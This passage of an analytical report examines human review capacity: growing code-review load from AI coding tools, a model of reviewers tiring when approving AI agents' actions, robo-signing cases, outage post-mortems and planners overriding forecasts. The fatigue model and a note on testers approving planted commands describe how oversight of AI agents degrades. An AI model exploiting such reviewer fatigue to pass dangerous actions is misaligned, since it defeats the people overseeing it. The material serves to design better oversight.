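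The firm's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Thorough review got slower, however. Among merged pull requests that received human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The firm had not capped its spending on AI tools and had a public target, so He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

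A much larger dataset suggests that the amount of code has grown faster than the number of pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimates that adopting interactive coding agents raised a developer's lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. If accurate, the first two estimates mean about five times as much code per pull request (8.41/1.65), although some of the extra code may be in personal projects that nobody reviews. Demirer and colleagues attribute the much smaller rise in releases to bottlenecks at the stages that still need people, including review. Their estimates don't separate the effect of review from that of the other stages, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

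The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey describe the same pressure. Of those asked how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 60% said they saw oversized pull requests more often and 13% less often. Keeping up had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and developers with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

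Developers who had used AI to help with reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with their review queue than those who hadn't, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to try it. Most respondents still said that AI had made their reviews both better and faster.

DORA's evidence also suggests a heavier review load, but it doesn't include counts of changes. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed 1,110 comments from Google engineers, collected in the third quarter of 2025. They concluded that time saved writing code often goes into checking it, and that when authors work faster, reviewers can end up with more to do. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA's later report on the return from AI investment treats instability as a cost, because more code moving faster can overwhelm manual review gates.

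Vendors publish counts, but these vary widely. Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that merged pull requests per developer increased by 98% in the company's 2025 data and by 16.2% in its 2026 data. Both figures are Faros's own, not DORA's.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

If people can review only so much with care, sending them more requests could reduce the number of bad ones they stop. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this for the actions of AI agents. An automatic filter scores the risk of each action, then either allows it or passes it to a person. The person's reliability is the chance that they stop a dangerous action they are shown. It is perfect up to a capacity of *C* reviews, then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2. For the review at position *n*,

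reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 reviewed. The chance of stopping a dangerous action then falls to 50% at the 50th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among those the person reviews. The expected number caught is the number of dangerous actions reviewed multiplied by the average reliability.

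- **Review all 500.** The reliabilities of the first 25 reviews add up to 25, those of the next 40 to 23.6, and those of the last 435 to 87. The total is 135.6, so the average is 135.6/500 = 0.271, and the reviewer catches 10 × 0.271 = 2.7.
- **Review 50, including 8 dangerous ones.** The first 25 reviews add up to 25 and the next 25 to 18.5. The average is 43.5/50 = 0.87, and the reviewer catches 8 × 0.87 = 7.0.
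- **Review 25, including 6 dangerous ones.** The average is 25/25 = 1, and the reviewer catches all 6.

| Actions reviewed | Dangerous actions caught | Missed by the filter | Missed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 0 | 7.3 |

The best of these options is in the middle because more reviews reduce one kind of miss and increase the other. Going from 25 reviews to 50 puts two more dangerous actions in front of the reviewer but adds about one miss through fatigue. Going from 50 to 500 puts the last two in front of the reviewer, who is by then so tired that they miss more than seven.

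Turan ran a similar simulation with 125 agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything let 57% through. No single percentage will suit every team. The best share here is far higher than the 10% in the example above, partly because so many of Turan's actions were dangerous.

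### How far to trust the model

Turan assumed this curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, and he acknowledges that the peak at a middle rate follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. He also acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer planted commands later in their sessions, but they refused only about 17% even at the start.

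The ranking stays the same even if fresh reviewers are imperfect. If reliability were half as high at every point, the three options would catch 1.4, 3.5 and 3.0 dangerous actions, so 50 reviews would still be best. How far reliability falls matters much more. With a floor of 0.7 instead of 0.2, reviewing all 500 actions would catch 7.2 and reviewing the filtered 50 would catch 7.1. On this model, a team whose reviewers tire only a little has no reason to show them fewer actions, except to save their time.

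The gain also depends on the filter. If the filter picked 50 actions at random, they would include one dangerous action on average, and the reviewer would catch an average of 0.9, compared with 2.7 from reviewing everything. The filter improves on full review only if the 50 include at least four of the ten dangerous actions. Any dangerous actions it misses go ahead without review.

The model also supports remedies other than filtering. If Ben reviewed the riskiest 50 actions first and then the other 450, he would catch about 7.4 dangerous actions, slightly more than if he stopped after 50. The extra reviews do harm only when they come before the dangerous actions. Ben could sort a queue of pull requests this way, but he couldn't sort permission prompts, which arrive one at a time while the agent waits. The shop could also divide the 500 actions among ten reviewers, who would together catch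 8.7 without any filter, though few companies would pay for that.

The model counts reviews but doesn't account for their length, so it assumes that reviewing a one-line correction is as tiring as reviewing a new payment system. It also doesn't account for how common dangerous actions are. In the example, 2% of all actions are dangerous, compared with 16% of the 50 left after filtering, and people find targets more reliably when targets are more common. The model may therefore understate the benefit of a good filter. But a reviewer who knows that a filter has already examined the actions might rely on it and look less closely.

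### Two cases of mass signing

Large organisations have sometimes collected signatures too fast for the signers to judge what they were signing. When US lenders wanted to repossess homes after the 2008 financial crisis, courts in many states required an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirmed the details of the debt from personal knowledge. A manager at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of what they stated. A month of eight-hour days has about 10,000 working minutes, so he had at most about a minute for each document.

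This practice became known as robo-signing. In autumn 2010, GMAC and other large lenders suspended foreclosures in many states while they reviewed their paperwork. In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

The health insurer Cigna had doctors sign denials even faster. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. The system marked mismatched claims for denial, and doctors signed off on them in batches. According to company documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending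 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that rate, Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. That doctor would have had about ten seconds for each if they had done nothing else for eight hours every workday. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

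Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It declined to elaborate. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the company did use the system for quick rejections, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built it, said no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

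In May 2023, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for documents about the practice. Two patients with Cigna health plans also sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna did not give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

Both cases can be explained without fatigue. The GMAC manager could in principle have opened each loan file, and he might have caught errors with only a few dozen documents a day. Cigna's doctors, according to former employees, didn't see the patient's records, so even a rested doctor with an hour for each claim would have lacked the evidence to overrule the system. A developer has a similar problem when a permission prompt doesn't show what a command will do.

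We also can't tell from the signatures how many of the decisions were wrong. Many of the homeowners were behind on their payments, and some of the Cigna claims may have been for tests the patients didn't need. Appeals are a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nicholas van Terheyden, a physician, had to go to an outside reviewer after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, the reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary.

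Both cases suggest a simple check that software companies could run on their own approval logs. Dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of approvals gives the most time, on average, that the reviewer could have spent on each. Someone who approved 2,000 pull requests in a month had at most five minutes for each, before subtracting time for meetings and their own work. This figure, if it is low enough, can prove that nobody examined the changes, which the approval rate can't. A high figure proves little, because a reviewer with an hour to spare can still approve a change in a second.

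## Which changes reach production without meeting a reviewer?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can catch only the changes that come up for review. A running service also depends on settings, data, access rights and other companies' software, and all of these can change without a pull request. The main routes past code review are:

- configuration and data files, which tell existing code what to do
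- feature switches, which turn part of a program on or off without a new release
- emergency fixes, for which companies shorten or skip the usual steps
- direct access to production, where someone changes the live system by hand
- suppliers' updates, which another company decides on

The best evidence about these routes comes from post-mortems, the reports that companies publish after an outage. In them, companies describe tests and rollouts in detail but rarely mention whether a second person approved the change. Post-mortems also cover only failures, so they can't show how often changes made by these routes go wrong.

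### Configuration and data files

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. On July 19, 2024, an update to that software crashed millions of Windows devices, The Hacker News (2024) reported.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program must pass automated and manual tests, then go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update was of the second kind, a file of patterns the program looks for, which CrowdStrike treated as configuration data, not code. After an automatic validator checked the file, CrowdStrike sent it out without a staged rollout.

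CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the program with a new type of pattern. The type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The test files and the first real ones had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place. The program therefore never needed the missing value.
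3. The July file had a specific pattern in the 21st place. The validator compared the file with the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and passed it.
4. On customers' machines, the program tried to read the 21st value, read past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't received it but couldn't repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again.

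A human approver would probably have approved the file too, because it matched the definition. Only someone who compared the definition with the program's code would have found the missing input. Loading the file on a few real Windows machines would have been a much better check.

At Google, new data triggered a fault in code that had already completed a staged rollout. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. On May 29, 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within quota. The region-by-region release caused no trouble because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. Service Control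 then crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

The code had presumably passed review, since Google's main repository requires a second engineer's approval. Perhaps no one reviewed the data, since Google (2025) at first described the trigger as an "invalid automated quota update". A reviewer might have noticed the blank fields, but would also have needed to know that the new code couldn't handle them.

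Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The feature came with a "red button", a switch that turned off the faulty part, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. One of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

Google says it would have caught the fault before release if it had put the feature behind a flag, a switch for turning it on gradually. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how Google can know this when the code ran in production for two weeks without failing. A flag would certainly have helped if the bad data had arrived while the feature was on in only a few regions. Otherwise, someone would have had to think of testing blank fields.

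In the third case, a program generated the faulty file at Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites. The file listed traits for recognising bots, and the program generated a new version every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network (Cloudflare, 2025). That makes 288 files a day, too many for anyone to approve by hand.

On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database the program used. The program's query then returned duplicate rows, which pushed the list past a limit of 200 traits. The software that handles traffic couldn't load the list and failed.

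The engineers were changing the database gradually, but this didn't contain the damage, because any updated part could produce a bad file for the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack. About three hours after the first errors, engineers stopped the program and put an older file in place by hand.

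Someone reviewing the permissions change could have prevented this outage, but only if they had known that a query in the bot-detection system depended on the old permissions.

### Switches and emergency fixes

Google's red button ended an outage. Less than six months later, a similar switch started one at Cloudflare.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that on December 5, 2025, it was protecting customers against a serious security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The protection required a larger memory buffer, which engineers were introducing gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, which took effect across the whole network within seconds.

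Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure for the switch. But nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the older version of Cloudflare's software for years. Websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change.

A second person would very likely have approved turning off the unused testing tool, because it looks safer than changing how live traffic is handled. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an engineering newsletter, called the change "seemingly innocent". The engineers had sent the risky-looking traffic change through the careful route but used the fast route for turning off the tool. Any system that lets people choose the route by how risky a change seems can fail in the same way.

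Cloudflare moved fast partly because attackers were likely to exploit the React flaw. Its *Code Orange* (2025), the plan that followed the two outages, describes near-instant deployment as often useful but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare had decided after the November outage to slow its configuration changes, but it hadn't finished the work by December.

The same plan also expanded Cloudflare's "break glass" procedures, which give certain people extra access in an emergency, bypassing the normal controls. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair, and the procedures covered only a few staff and tools. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it has since built backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed its use with more than 200 people.

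Wider emergency access should shorten outages, but it also lets more people bypass the usual checks. The FCA's figures on emergency changes may be too incomplete to show whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

### Direct access to production

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after a technician made a mistake while installing software by hand. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives the details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

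Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once activated it. When trading opened, the old code kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades, which eventually cost Knight roughly $10 million for each minute.

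Installing the code in stages over several days didn't protect Knight, because the orders that relied on the reused setting didn't arrive until August 1. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but no one acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

While the orders were going out, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This activated the old code on those servers as well and made the losses worse.

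The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. Of the cases here, this is the one where a second person would most likely have helped, because comparing eight servers takes a few minutes and doesn't require understanding the code. A code reviewer could have read the new code perfectly and still not have known that one server lacked it.

Amazon's recent outages are harder to interpret because the company and the press disagree about them. The first, in December 2025, affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times attributed it to AI. Amazon blames a user error, a role with misconfigured access rights, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

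Amazon denies that AI was the cause, but that leaves open whether an AI tool was in use at the time. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that people or tools could previously get some kinds of access without it. This remedy makes sense whether or not an AI tool was involved, because an agent with excessive access rights can do much the same damage as a person with those rights.

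In March 2026, several outages hit Amazon's retail website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week, including one of six hours that kept shoppers from checking out. The dispute concerns both the causes and Amazon's response:

| | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
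| Role of AI | "GenAI-assisted changes" were a factor in a series of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's sign-off | No such requirement exists |
| Changes to critical systems | For 90 days, two people must review each change to about 335 systems | Its statement on the outages doesn't mention this |

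The claim about AI-assisted changes comes from an Amazon document, and the Financial Times saw two versions of it. According to Roytburg, Amazon deleted the reference before the meeting it had prepared the document for. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both the newspaper's report of the senior sign-off rule and Amazon's denial. Business Insider reported the 90-day regime, and NDTV summarises that report.

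Both sides accept that the outages happened and that an AI tool played a part in one of them. Amazon says that an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. By this account, the AI's advice went through a person before it affected the live system, but that person acted on it.

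The 90-day regime is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the regime covers every change to critical systems and Amazon has denied only having a rule about engineers who use AI. Roytburg reports that CNBC also quoted an internal note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site.

According to NDTV's summary of internal documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the March 5 outage, which followed a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If that is accurate, the change bypassed sign-off, and requiring two reviewers instead of one would not have stopped it unless Amazon also blocked deployments that skip approval.

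### Suppliers' updates

A new version of a software library usually reaches a company as a pull request, which a developer can refuse. Cloud services and self-updating programs usually change without the customer's approval. Google's outage interrupted online orders and payments at Ventrata, and nobody there could have reviewed the policy data that caused it.

CrowdStrike's customers had a setting to hold back new versions of the program, but it didn't cover the pattern files. A cautious customer could therefore have tested every new version for weeks and still received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

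CrowdStrike has since let customers choose when and where to install the pattern files. A hospital could now install each file on a few office computers first and on its wards a day later. The wards would then get protection against new attacks a day later, and this approach works well only if somebody is watching the office computers.

### How staged rollout and automatic rollback work

Many of these faults came from an interaction between two parts of a system, each of which looked fine separately. Reviewers can't be expected to foresee every such interaction, so companies also rely on staged rollouts like AWS's, which act after approval. Cloudflare describes the one that it already used for software before the two outages:

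1. The team that owns a service decides which measurements, such as the error rate, will show success or failure, how quickly the new version should spread, and what should happen if it fails.
2. The new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees.
3. If the measurements stay within their limits, the system extends the new version to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and checks again at each stage.
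4. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system restores the old version automatically and can alert the team.

The benefit comes from affecting fewer customers for less time. In the December outage, 28% of traffic failed for about 25 minutes, equivalent to a complete outage of seven minutes (0.28 × 25). If the same change had gone to 1% of the network and the system had reversed it after five minutes, the equivalent would have been 0.014 minutes (0.01 × 0.28 × 5), or less than a second.

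Automatic rollback didn't help in either Cloudflare outage because configuration changes bypassed it. By May 2026, the company had built a system called Snapstone, which packages a setting or data file and releases it in stages as if it were software. Cloudflare says that a file like the one from November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the problem. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because the bad file immediately caused errors, which the system measures. Cloudflare also says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still can.

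CrowdStrike now releases its pattern files in stages too, and Google promised to roll out its policy data gradually. Cloudflare added human review for code that an AI reviewer flags as breaking the company's engineering rules, but none of the three companies relied mainly on adding human approvers.

Rolling out data in stages has its own risks. Google's quota data was meant to be the same everywhere, and Hochstein wonders whether regions holding different versions of it will cause a future outage.

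### Harms that a rollout misses

A staged rollout limits the harm from a fault only if the fault appears in time, among the customers who get the change first, and in something the system measures. Even then, rolling back repairs the damage only if the damage is reversible.

Hochstein calls a fault like Google's a "land mine" because it stays harmless until something sets it off. Google's was triggered two weeks after the release, when the code was already running in every region. Waiting longer at each stage wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the fault depended on an event rather than on elapsed time. Other faults do develop over time, as when a program uses a little more memory every day and fails after three weeks.

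Rare faults can also go undetected. Suppose the online shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and sends a tenth of them through a new version for the first hour. If the new version mishandles one order in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of those 1,000 orders will go wrong, and a single failure would look like noise. Once the new version handles every order, about 24 customers a day will have a problem.

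Some serious faults cause no errors. If the shop's new version shows customers each other's addresses, every page loads normally and the error rate stays flat. A delivery charge that is much too low might even increase orders. To catch such faults, someone has to think of a measurement that would reveal them, or notice them in review. Rolling back also doesn't undo a leak, because people have already seen the data. The rollout may limit how many customers' addresses leak, but if a password to the whole customer database leaks, a single exposure can be enough to compromise every customer's data.

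Another Cloudflare outage in 2026 showed that deleted data is a problem for the same reason. Some customers use their own blocks of internet addresses on Cloudflare's network, and staff removed these blocks by hand when a customer asked. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the company was automating this job as part of the plan to make its changes safer.

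A scheduled task was supposed to request the list of blocks awaiting deletion. Because its request left out a value, it received the list of all customers' blocks and began to delete them. An engineer found and stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks from the internet. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours.

The team completed code review and initial tests before the release, but both focused on the steps a customer would take, and neither covered a task that changed customers' data automatically. The release did not bypass review, but the review failed to catch the fault.

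Stopping the task prevented further deletions but didn't reverse the earlier ones. Customers could restore some blocks themselves, and Cloudflare had recovered about 800 by around 20:20 UTC, an hour and a half after the task stopped. For the other 300 or so, the task had also removed the settings that linked the addresses to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to restore those settings on every machine in the network, which took until 23:03.

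Cloudflare also plans to save snapshots of the data so that engineers can quickly return to a working version. It plans to add a circuit breaker as well, which would automatically halt changes when addresses disappear too quickly or in too large a number. This could have stopped the February task long before the engineer did, without anyone having to find the bug first.

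## What do human approvals add in automated ordering, warehousing and delivery?

People have good reason to check an automated order before it goes out, because a retailer that orders ten times too many umbrellas can't reverse the delivery the way a software company rolls back a release. These checks are also easier to evaluate than code reviews, where a rejected change never runs. When a planner changes a sales forecast, the software's original figure stays on record, so researchers can compare both figures with actual sales.

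### From forecast to dispatch

Suppose the online shop sells umbrellas. Its software works through five steps:

1. It forecasts next month's sales from past sales.
2. It compares the forecast with the stock on hand and the supplier's delivery time, and recommends an order.
3. It allocates the delivery between the shop's two warehouses.
4. When a customer buys an umbrella, it tells a packer which box to use.
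5. It assigns the parcel to a van and a route, and the van leaves.

A planner may have to approve every recommendation or only the exceptions, such as an unusually large order. Either way, the planner can usually override the software.

The number of decisions often determines which role people can play. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a British retailer whose four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. In a 40-hour week, each could have spent about 22 seconds per forecast. They adjusted about 8%, which left four or five minutes for each adjustment. At a food manufacturer with far fewer products, staff adjusted 91%.

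### Which forecasts do people improve?

A larger study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual outcomes at the retailer, the food manufacturer, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. People's adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

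A working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives figures for the three manufacturers. "Larger" and "smaller" here mean above and below the median size:

| | Forecasts raised (4,013) | Forecasts lowered (3,392) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error before adjustment | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
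| Larger adjustments in the right direction | 74% | 79% |
| Smaller adjustments in the right direction | 55% | 63% |

The median error of the raised forecasts fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a typical increase helped slightly. The average error still rose because a minority of the increases were very bad.

Fildes and Goodwin blame the bad increases on optimism. Planners expected too much of sales promotions, and their colleagues in marketing encouraged them. Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better because planners make them only when they have good information, knowing that senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Planners seemed to make some of the small changes mainly to show that they were still doing their job.

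According to Fildes and Goodwin, the manufacturers' adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and would have cut it by more than 20 if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. The larger figure appears to be an average over just the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the improvement would have been about 9 points, two and a half times what the planners achieved.

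The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Measuring that error against actual sales was unfair to the forecasters, who were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out. But they called that figure a forecast, and a colleague who took it for a prediction of sales would have been misled too.

A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings change more of the forecasts presented early on, and that as people tire they approve later ones with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but Anthropic's testers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

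Newer evidence is less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. The researchers found weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and planners often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for the planners' bias improved the adjusted forecasts, so a company may be able to keep its planners' knowledge while removing some of their optimism.

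### Do overrides make money?

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily raise profit, because an error on a cheap, slow-selling part costs little. Two field experiments in car-parts retail measured profit directly and had opposite headline results.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), a retailer let its merchants, the staff who manage its product ranges, override the decisions of a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products with growing sales but lowered them on mature and declining products.

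*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested a different kind of override, in which merchants could change the forecast that went into the inventory algorithm. This raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone.

The difference may arise because merchants who change the forecast supply information but leave the calculation to the software, while those who change the final decision also replace the calculation. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test. In both experiments, people helped most with new products.

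The benefit in the 2025 experiment was concentrated in a small share of products, according to its web appendix. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For the 521 products in their growth stage, the merchants cut the average squared forecast error by about 61%. For established products, the error was almost the same with and without the merchants' input.

The fifth of products that had earned the most gross margin in the previous year accounted for 97% of the net benefit from the merchants' changes. In three of the lower-margin tenths, the changes reduced profit. If the merchants had reviewed only the top 30% of products by margin, the company would have gained about 7% more from their work than it did when they reviewed everything. This cut-off comes from the results themselves, so it would need to be confirmed on new data, but a company can rank its products by last year's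 margin before it decides what to review.

The merchants didn't concentrate on these products of their own accord. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of the high-margin ones and 79% of the low-margin ones. They intervened on most products, including those where they had little to add, so rubber-stamping was not the problem here.

### Why a small correction can make things worse

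Kesavan and colleagues explain the harm with a short derivation. Let *e* be the software's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and *a* the planner's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is *e* + *a*, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is

var(*e* + *a*) = var(*e*) + var(*a*) + 2cov(*e*, *a*).

The covariance, cov(*e*, *a*), is negative if the planner tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustment reduces the spread only if cov(*e*, *a*) is below −½var(*a*). The planner's useful information therefore has to outweigh the noise that the planner's own guesses add.

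In the experiment, the merchants' adjustments added about 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance term removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

For a simpler case, suppose the forecast for umbrellas is always wrong by 20, equally often too high or too low. If a planner adjusts it by 10, the error falls to 10 when the direction is right and rises to 30 when it is wrong. If the planner is right a share *r* of the time, the average squared error is 100*r* + 900(1 − *r*). The unadjusted forecast has a squared error of 400, so the planner has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to improve on it.

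The manufacturers' planners were right about 55% of the time when they made smaller increases. A change of 2 umbrellas instead of 10 lowers the threshold to 52.5%, but the planner's time probably costs more than such a small correction saves.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, similarly found that managers improved forecasts when the software had little history to learn from or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when they gave in to pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. Managers can get the timing of orders wrong as well as the quantity. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), another field experiment, found that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to order when it recommended nothing.

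### Discretion on the warehouse floor

A packer has seconds to decide whether to follow the software. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's slides summarising the study, about three quarters of box changes were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer.

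Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from the algorithm's solution. Sometimes the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't, perhaps that a coat will fold smaller than its listed dimensions, and finds a better solution. At other times the algorithm's solution would work, but the worker can't or won't carry out such an exact arrangement.

The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They assigned orders at random to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Alibaba achieved this without requiring workers to follow the instructions, by learning from their past overrides which instructions were impractical.

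In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about software that decides where warehouse employees should work. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) summarises the report. One tool rechecks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving people from quiet areas to busy ones. The documents project savings of nearly 7 million labour hours a year. But managers kept overriding the tools, and some asked engineers to turn them off. They complained that the software overreacted to brief lulls, took people away from urgent work and didn't account for who was good at which job.

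Some managers may have had a worse reason, which was to keep spare staff so that their own area could meet its targets, even if another area went short. The documents also describe overstaffing and "hidden" hours, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

One planning document listed "hard enforcement" as the end goal for 2026. Amazon says the report's premise is wrong, it is testing the tools at a few US sites, and managers still make the final staffing decisions. If Amazon did enforce the recommendations, a manager might still have to sign off the staffing plan but could no longer refuse it, so the sign-off would stop being binding.

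Another document argues that Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. That is partly true, because when managers don't follow a recommendation, nobody learns what would have happened if they had. But enforcing the recommendations everywhere would hide what the managers would have achieved on their own. Amazon could measure both by enforcing them on randomly chosen shifts, much as the car-parts retailer compared products with and without its merchants' adjustments.

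### The medicine that can't leave without a signature

A planner may choose to override an order or leave it alone. In the EU, a batch of medicine can't go on sale until a Qualified Person, a specialist with legal responsibility for batch release, has certified it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out the procedure:

1. The manufacturer makes and tests the batch. Until certification, the batch stays at the site or travels under quarantine to another approved one.
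2. The Qualified Person establishes that the batch complies with its marketing authorisation (the official permission to sell the medicine) and with good manufacturing practice, or GMP, the EU's quality rules for making medicines.
3. The Qualified Person certifies the batch in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years.
4. The site that holds the batch receives formal notice and moves it to saleable stock.

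Labels, separate storage areas or computer systems must keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock. For medicines made outside the EU, the Qualified Person must usually also ensure that a laboratory in a member state has tested the batch, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country.

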